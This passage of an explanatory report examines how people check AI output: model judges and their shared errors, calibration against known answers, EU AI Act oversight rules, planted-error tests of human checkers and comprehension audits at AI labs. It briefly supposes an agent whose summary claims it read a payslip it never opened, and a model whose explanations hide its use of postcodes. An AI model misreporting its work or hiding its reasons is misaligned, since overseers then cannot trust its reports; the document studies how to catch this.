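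Each proof covers only the property in its statement. Suppose a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error, as long as it runs one task at a time and its input stays below a set size. This is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, several tasks at once, or whether the program gives the right results. The bank's leap-year function could be proved memory-safe and still be wrong about 2100.

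The bank could ask for a proof that the function follows the leap-year rule, but somebody would first have to write the rule correctly. A proof that the function returns "yes" exactly when 4 divides the year would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the function is correct, because some years divisible by 4, such as 1900, are not leap years. People can look up the leap-year rule, but nobody has a comparable rule for whether a summary is fair or a letter to a customer is tactful.

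### Models that judge other models

For such tasks, developers often use a second language model as the judge. They give it the question, the answer and a set of instructions, and it returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict. It can also compare two answers and pick the better one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses a judge in both ways, with the answers in shuffled order because the order can sway the verdict. Judges can also favour long answers and answers they wrote themselves.

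A person can at least read the criterion in a test or a formal statement, but a model judge's criterion depends on both its instructions and its parameters. Two judges with the same instructions can therefore apply different standards, and a person can't detect the difference by reading the instructions.

Model judges are attractive because they cost much less than human reviewers. The bank's officer takes three minutes to check a file, at $1.50, so 10,000 files would take 500 hours and cost $15,000. A model judge that processes 2,000 tokens per file, at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, would check all 10,000 for $40. It could finish the same day, without a human checker's lapses in attention. Even if the real price were 20 times higher, the bank could afford to judge every decision instead of a sample.

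### When two judges agree

Since judges are so cheap, it is tempting to use two and accept whatever both accept. How much the second one adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of wrong answers that both judges accept as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each judge accepts alone, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes, which requires equal error rates.

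Take 1,000 wrong loan decisions and two judges that each accept 20% of them. One judge alone would let 200 through. With both, the number depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between errors | Share of wrong decisions that both accept | Wrong decisions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 4% + 0.25 × 16% = 8% | 80 |
| 1 | 4% + 16% = 20% | 200 |

A manager who assumed the judges were independent would expect 40 errors, but a correlation of only 0.25 doubles that number. At a correlation of 1, the second judge catches nothing that the first missed, although their perfect agreement might reassure the manager.

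Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations in 15 open-weight models, which judged true and false claims from five datasets. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", a pair of models jointly accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.25. In the worst results, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. This figure is high partly because half of all the claims were false, a larger share than is usual among a good model's answers.

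Choosing judges from different model families helped less than one might hope. The researchers tested this on verdicts read from the models' internal activity instead of their text. With one way of reading the activity, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of the two models matters much more than whether they come from different families. Larger panels also add less than their size suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes would.

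Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their example, two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. Anyone can count these 6 contradictions without doing the arithmetic. In the other 4 pairs, at least one judge rejects the true claim, so nobody can tell from the answers alone which claim is false. The count is therefore only a minimum for the number of shared errors, and it can be close to zero for judges that have learned to be consistent, however often they are wrong.

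The claims were short and fixed. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that models' errors may overlap more when one model judges text written by another, as most model judges do.

### Errors that a judge can't repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model is worse at judging errors it can't fix. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software and mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them. One kind of error left out a crucial detail. For example, a command to delete a website's inactive accounts would become a command to delete all its accounts.

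The experiment then had three steps:

1. A small model, Qwen3-8B, revised each faulty answer twice, once with a hint from a simulated user and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only the version with the hint fixed the error, so they knew which version was better.
2. Gemini 3 Flash also tried to fix each faulty answer, with and without the hint.
3. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the small model's two versions and chose the better one.

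Gemini chose the right version 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without a hint, but only 72.2% of the time when it needed the hint. The judge was therefore less reliable on errors it would also have left in its own work. A model used to check its own output, or that of a similar model, will probably do worse on the errors that remain than on errors in general.

On feedback from real conversations, a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the version that had solved the user's problem in only 34% to 54% of cases. That result is less certain for two reasons. The judge could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily pick the worse version in the remaining cases. A model judge had also been used to determine which version solved the problem. Its agreement with a human annotator was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations, on a scale where 1 is perfect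 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### Calibrating a judge against known answers

The two agreement scores also show when a judge is worth using. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that when AI evaluates AI there is "no external ground truth", so repeated checks may never catch an error that a model learned in training. People can supply some ground truth by checking a sample themselves and comparing the judge's results with their own. They have some reason to trust SourceCheckup, the system for checking medical citations, because its developers compared its judgments with those of three doctors.

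Suppose the bank has established the right answer for 1,000 past decisions, of which 900 were correct and 100 wrong. The judge accepts 96% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 90% of 10,000 new decisions. If its error rates have stayed the same, the share of new decisions that are wrong is

(0.96 − 0.90) ÷ (0.96 − 0.20) ≈ 7.9%

About 630 of the 1,000 decisions the judge rejected would be wrong, as would about 160 of the 9,000 it accepted. Without the sample, the bank might have assumed that all the rejected decisions were wrong and all the accepted ones were right. An officer who read the rejected files would still find far more errors than in a random sample of the same size.

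The last figure is rough. The sample has only 100 wrong decisions, so the judge's true acceptance rate for errors could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%, which would leave between about 90 and 250 wrong decisions. More known errors would narrow the range, but somebody has to find them first, and a rare kind of error may not appear in the sample.

The calculation also assumes that new errors resemble the old ones. If the bank switches to a better loan model, the easy errors may disappear and leave the ones the judge can't recognise. The judge would then accept more decisions, which would look like an improvement in the loan model. To find out how much of that improvement was real, the officer would have to check a new sample by hand, including files the judge had accepted.

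## What rules on human oversight ask of checkers

The bank's officer needs time to check that new sample and the authority to act on the results. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to provide some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the bank's loan model, but not a general chatbot that a café owner asks about a contract.

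### What the AI Act requires

Developers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", they also have to enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things:

| What overseers must be able to do | What the bank's officer would need |
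|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Expertise in lending, error rates measured on similar files, and time to read |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Independent evidence, such as payslips and bank statements |
| Interpret the output correctly, using the tools available | An explanation the officer can test, for example by changing the postcode |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Authority, and no penalty for using it |
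| Stop the system safely | A stop control, and some sign that the system is failing |

The Act mainly strengthens the officer's authority. It gives the officer powers to override and stop the system, and the European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, also required organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Organisations had to suspend the system if they had reason to think it posed a risk.

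Neither article of the Act sets a minimum time per decision, a share of decisions that someone must read, or a maximum miss rate. Guidelines, technical standards and courts will have to settle what "effectively" means.

Awareness of automation bias may make the officer more suspicious, but it doesn't show which decisions are wrong. Article 14 also doesn't require explanations to be faithful. A developer could supply self-explanations that mention only debt, and the officer could interpret every one correctly without learning that the model also uses the postcode.

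For most systems, Article 14 doesn't explicitly require independent evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes what such evidence could look like in air traffic control, where controllers compare an AI's warnings with flight strips (records of individual flights) and alerts from ground staff. A disagreement can expose an error in the AI.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second checker adds less protection if both checkers compare the same blurred photographs, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

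None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect for most listed uses, including credit scoring, in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. They did not change the wording of Article 14, but they weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI, so organisations now only have to take measures that support such knowledge.

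Systems already in use on the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If the bank introduces its model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Article 14 may never apply to it.

### How required oversight can give false assurance

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a computer, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

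An organisation can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Giving that person discretion helps only if they use it well. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which increased detention. Policies on meaningful human involvement usually call for explanations and warn against relying too much on the algorithm. But in some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

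How often people agree with an algorithm doesn't show whether they are checking it properly, because a perfect checker would agree with a 99% accurate model 99% of the time. Yet some guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that people are approving the algorithm's decisions without checking them.

Required oversight can do harm if it persuades officials to approve a system they would otherwise reject. Suppose a regulator will allow the bank's model if at most 4% of its decisions are wrong after review. The model gets 10% wrong, and the bank truthfully reports that its officer catches 70% of the errors in the files examined. The regulator expects 3% of decisions to remain wrong and approves the model. But the officer has time for only 600 of every 1,000 files, so 5.8% remain wrong.

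Oversight can also shift the blame for these errors. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the system's suppliers more responsible than the investigators, because they decided to use the system.

Green proposes that before government agencies use an algorithm, they publish evidence that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. The evidence Green reviews mostly concerns risk scores and other predictions, not language models. Some of it is more encouraging. For example, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green accepts that better training and design might improve oversight, but doubts that they can fully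 solve the problem. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff who are then asked to find its mistakes.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Other researchers have tried to specify when oversight does work. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overseers are effective if and only if they have:

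- **causal power**, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it
- **epistemic access**, enough knowledge of the system, the situation and the likely results of stepping in
- **self-control**, the ability to direct their own actions and attention
- **fitting intentions**, the will to do the job properly

How much power and knowledge an overseer needs depends on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that interesting, meaningful work could strengthen people's intentions.

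Green's evidence is compatible with these four conditions, because it may show only that the overseers lacked one of them. The dispute is over whether organisations can meet them all. The bank can give its officer authority, rest and a reason to care. Giving the officer epistemic access is harder, because the officer may know how often the model is wrong without knowing whether a particular refusal depended on the postcode.

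An organisation can test its oversight arrangements before relying on them. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose running an AI agent on typical cases to find the rule for referring cases to people that needs the least human review while still meeting a reliability target. The organisation then tests that rule, unchanged, on new cases. In their test on medical records, two almost equally accurate systems needed very different amounts of human review.

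This approach requires a figure for how well reviewers perform. If the bank assumed its officer caught every error, it could approve an arrangement that fails in practice.

### Measuring checkers with known errors

The bank can measure its officer's performance by inserting errors it already knows about. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, describes a procedure for testing AI models that evaluate chemistry results. The bank could adapt it for people:

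1. Specialists confirm that the model's output is correct for a set of past files.
2. They copy each output and change one fact, such as debts of $1,800 to $800.
3. The bank mixes the originals and altered copies into its officers' ordinary work, without giving any officer both versions of the same file.
4. It counts how many altered copies the officers reject, which gives the catch rate, and how many originals they reject, which gives the false alarm rate.
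5. It removes all the test files before sending out any decisions.

Changing only one fact shows what the officer missed. Including the originals prevents an officer from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Lavinda tried the procedure on the free version of ChatGPT, using one correct case and five altered ones. The model found three of the five errors when asked to evaluate the results. It found the other two after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant had seen a problem. In one case it identified a wrong unit but got the corrected calculation wrong. The bank should therefore record separately whether an officer finds an error and whether they fix it correctly.

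Researchers have also planted errors for people to find. In a study by Dong and colleagues, experts caught 44% of the planted errors. It is less clear whether regular tests keep people alert over months of checking a language model's output.

If an officer catches about 70% of errors, a test with 80 altered files would measure that rate to within about 10 percentage points. Checking those files and 80 originals would take the officer eight hours and cost $240. If specialists needed 15 minutes to prepare each altered file, the preparation would take another 20 hours.

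Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a single miss is weak evidence of fatigue, because an alert officer who catches 70% of test errors would still miss 30%, and would miss two in a row by chance 9% of the time.

A more serious problem is that people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. An officer might catch 90% of misread figures and none of the model's more unusual mistakes. The bank can partly solve this by reusing real errors from past decisions, but these include only errors that somebody found, so the measured catch rate may still be too high.

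Known errors are harder to create for explanations. A false figure in an explanation tests whether the officer checks its argument, but not whether they can tell if the explanation is faithful. To test that, the bank would need a model with a known hidden influence, such as one it had trained to use postcodes while its explanations mentioned only debt. An officer could not detect this influence just by reading the explanations, but the test could show whether officers think to change the postcode and run the model again.

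### Designing work around attention

A bank that knows its officer misses 30% of errors still needs a way to lower that rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend designing the software and the working day around the limits of human attention.

At the bank, the software could prompt the officer to record a decision before showing the model's. An agent could gather documents freely but would need approval to send a refusal. The software would group related actions for review instead of interrupting the officer for each one, and automatic checks would handle the arithmetic. Before an important approval, the software might prompt the officer to say what evidence would change their mind.

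Managers would schedule breaks and have officers alternate between working with and without the model, so that they keep their skills. They would avoid setting targets for how many files officers approve. If officers started approving files faster without rejecting more, managers would investigate whether they were still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people know about it. For example, an officer could leave each file open for longer.

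Researchers have tested some of these measures separately. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they first made their own decision. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Researchers haven't tested the proposals together, so nobody knows how much the combination would reduce the number of errors checkers miss.

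These measures would take time. The officer now checks 600 files in 30 hours and catches 42 errors. If recording a decision first adds a minute to each file, the officer can check only 450 files in the same time and has to catch 93% of the errors in them to still find 42. If the officer instead takes a ten-minute break every hour, the officer can check 500 files and has to catch 84%. The bank could limit the extra time by using the slowest measures only for decisions that would do the most harm if wrong.

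Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to AI agents without such measures, because a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise and follow over many steps. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adapt. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, but it doesn't show that their measures would work. An employer could test the measures by introducing them for some officers but not others and comparing how many planted errors each group misses.

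These measures do little to make explanations easier to verify. Mitchell and colleagues themselves point out that people seldom read explanations closely, and that a wrong explanation can increase trust. They suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. This could reveal that the agent never opened a payslip it reported reading. But the log wouldn't explain whether the agent refused the applicant because of the payslip or the postcode.

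### Asking people to explain AI-made work

An attentive person may still approve work they don't understand, especially when an AI produced most of it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose testing for this at leading AI companies. Suppose an agent writes a new filter for training data, and a researcher accepts it because the resulting model scores better. An audit would have four stages:

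1. Independent experts who work inside the company select the filter because it is important, because there are signs that nobody reviewed it, or at random. They study it without telling the team.
2. They call the team to a meeting, at notice too short for the team to learn the work from scratch.
3. For up to 90 minutes, the team explains what the filter removes, why they chose that design, how they tested it and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.
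4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company has to halt the release of everything that depends on the filter until the team has closed the gap.

Each important part needs someone on the team who understands it, but no one person has to know everything. The team can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for failing. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release its work and force it to withdraw affected releases.

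No company has tried this yet. There are precedents, such as the exams nuclear reactor operators take, but people understand reactors much better than they understand language models. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The prospect of an audit might therefore lead people to check better, even on work that auditors never select.

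The proposed trial would consist of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of the company's work would fail an audit. Over three months, it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 52 hours per audit, excluding time to train the auditors and give them access. The trial would show whether auditors agree on grades and can finish on schedule. But if every team passed, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

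The greatest threat to the proposal is probably that auditors depend on the companies they audit. There are few such companies, and an auditor who halts a release may lose future access or income. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the law could require external audits and stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Until the law does so, companies can weaken or refuse the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but neither agreement covers testing what staff understand.

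Even an honest pass wouldn't show that the work was correct. The proposed grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding, so a team could explain a poor experiment clearly and pass.

The audits also leave a model's own explanations largely untested. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the whole industry struggles to do so. The researcher could explain every line of the filter and still not know why the agent designed it that way. If the agent said it removed certain websites because they were inaccurate, the team could check whether they were. To find out whether that was the agent's reason, they would have to change the evidence about the sites' accuracy, rerun the agent several times and see whether its choices changed.
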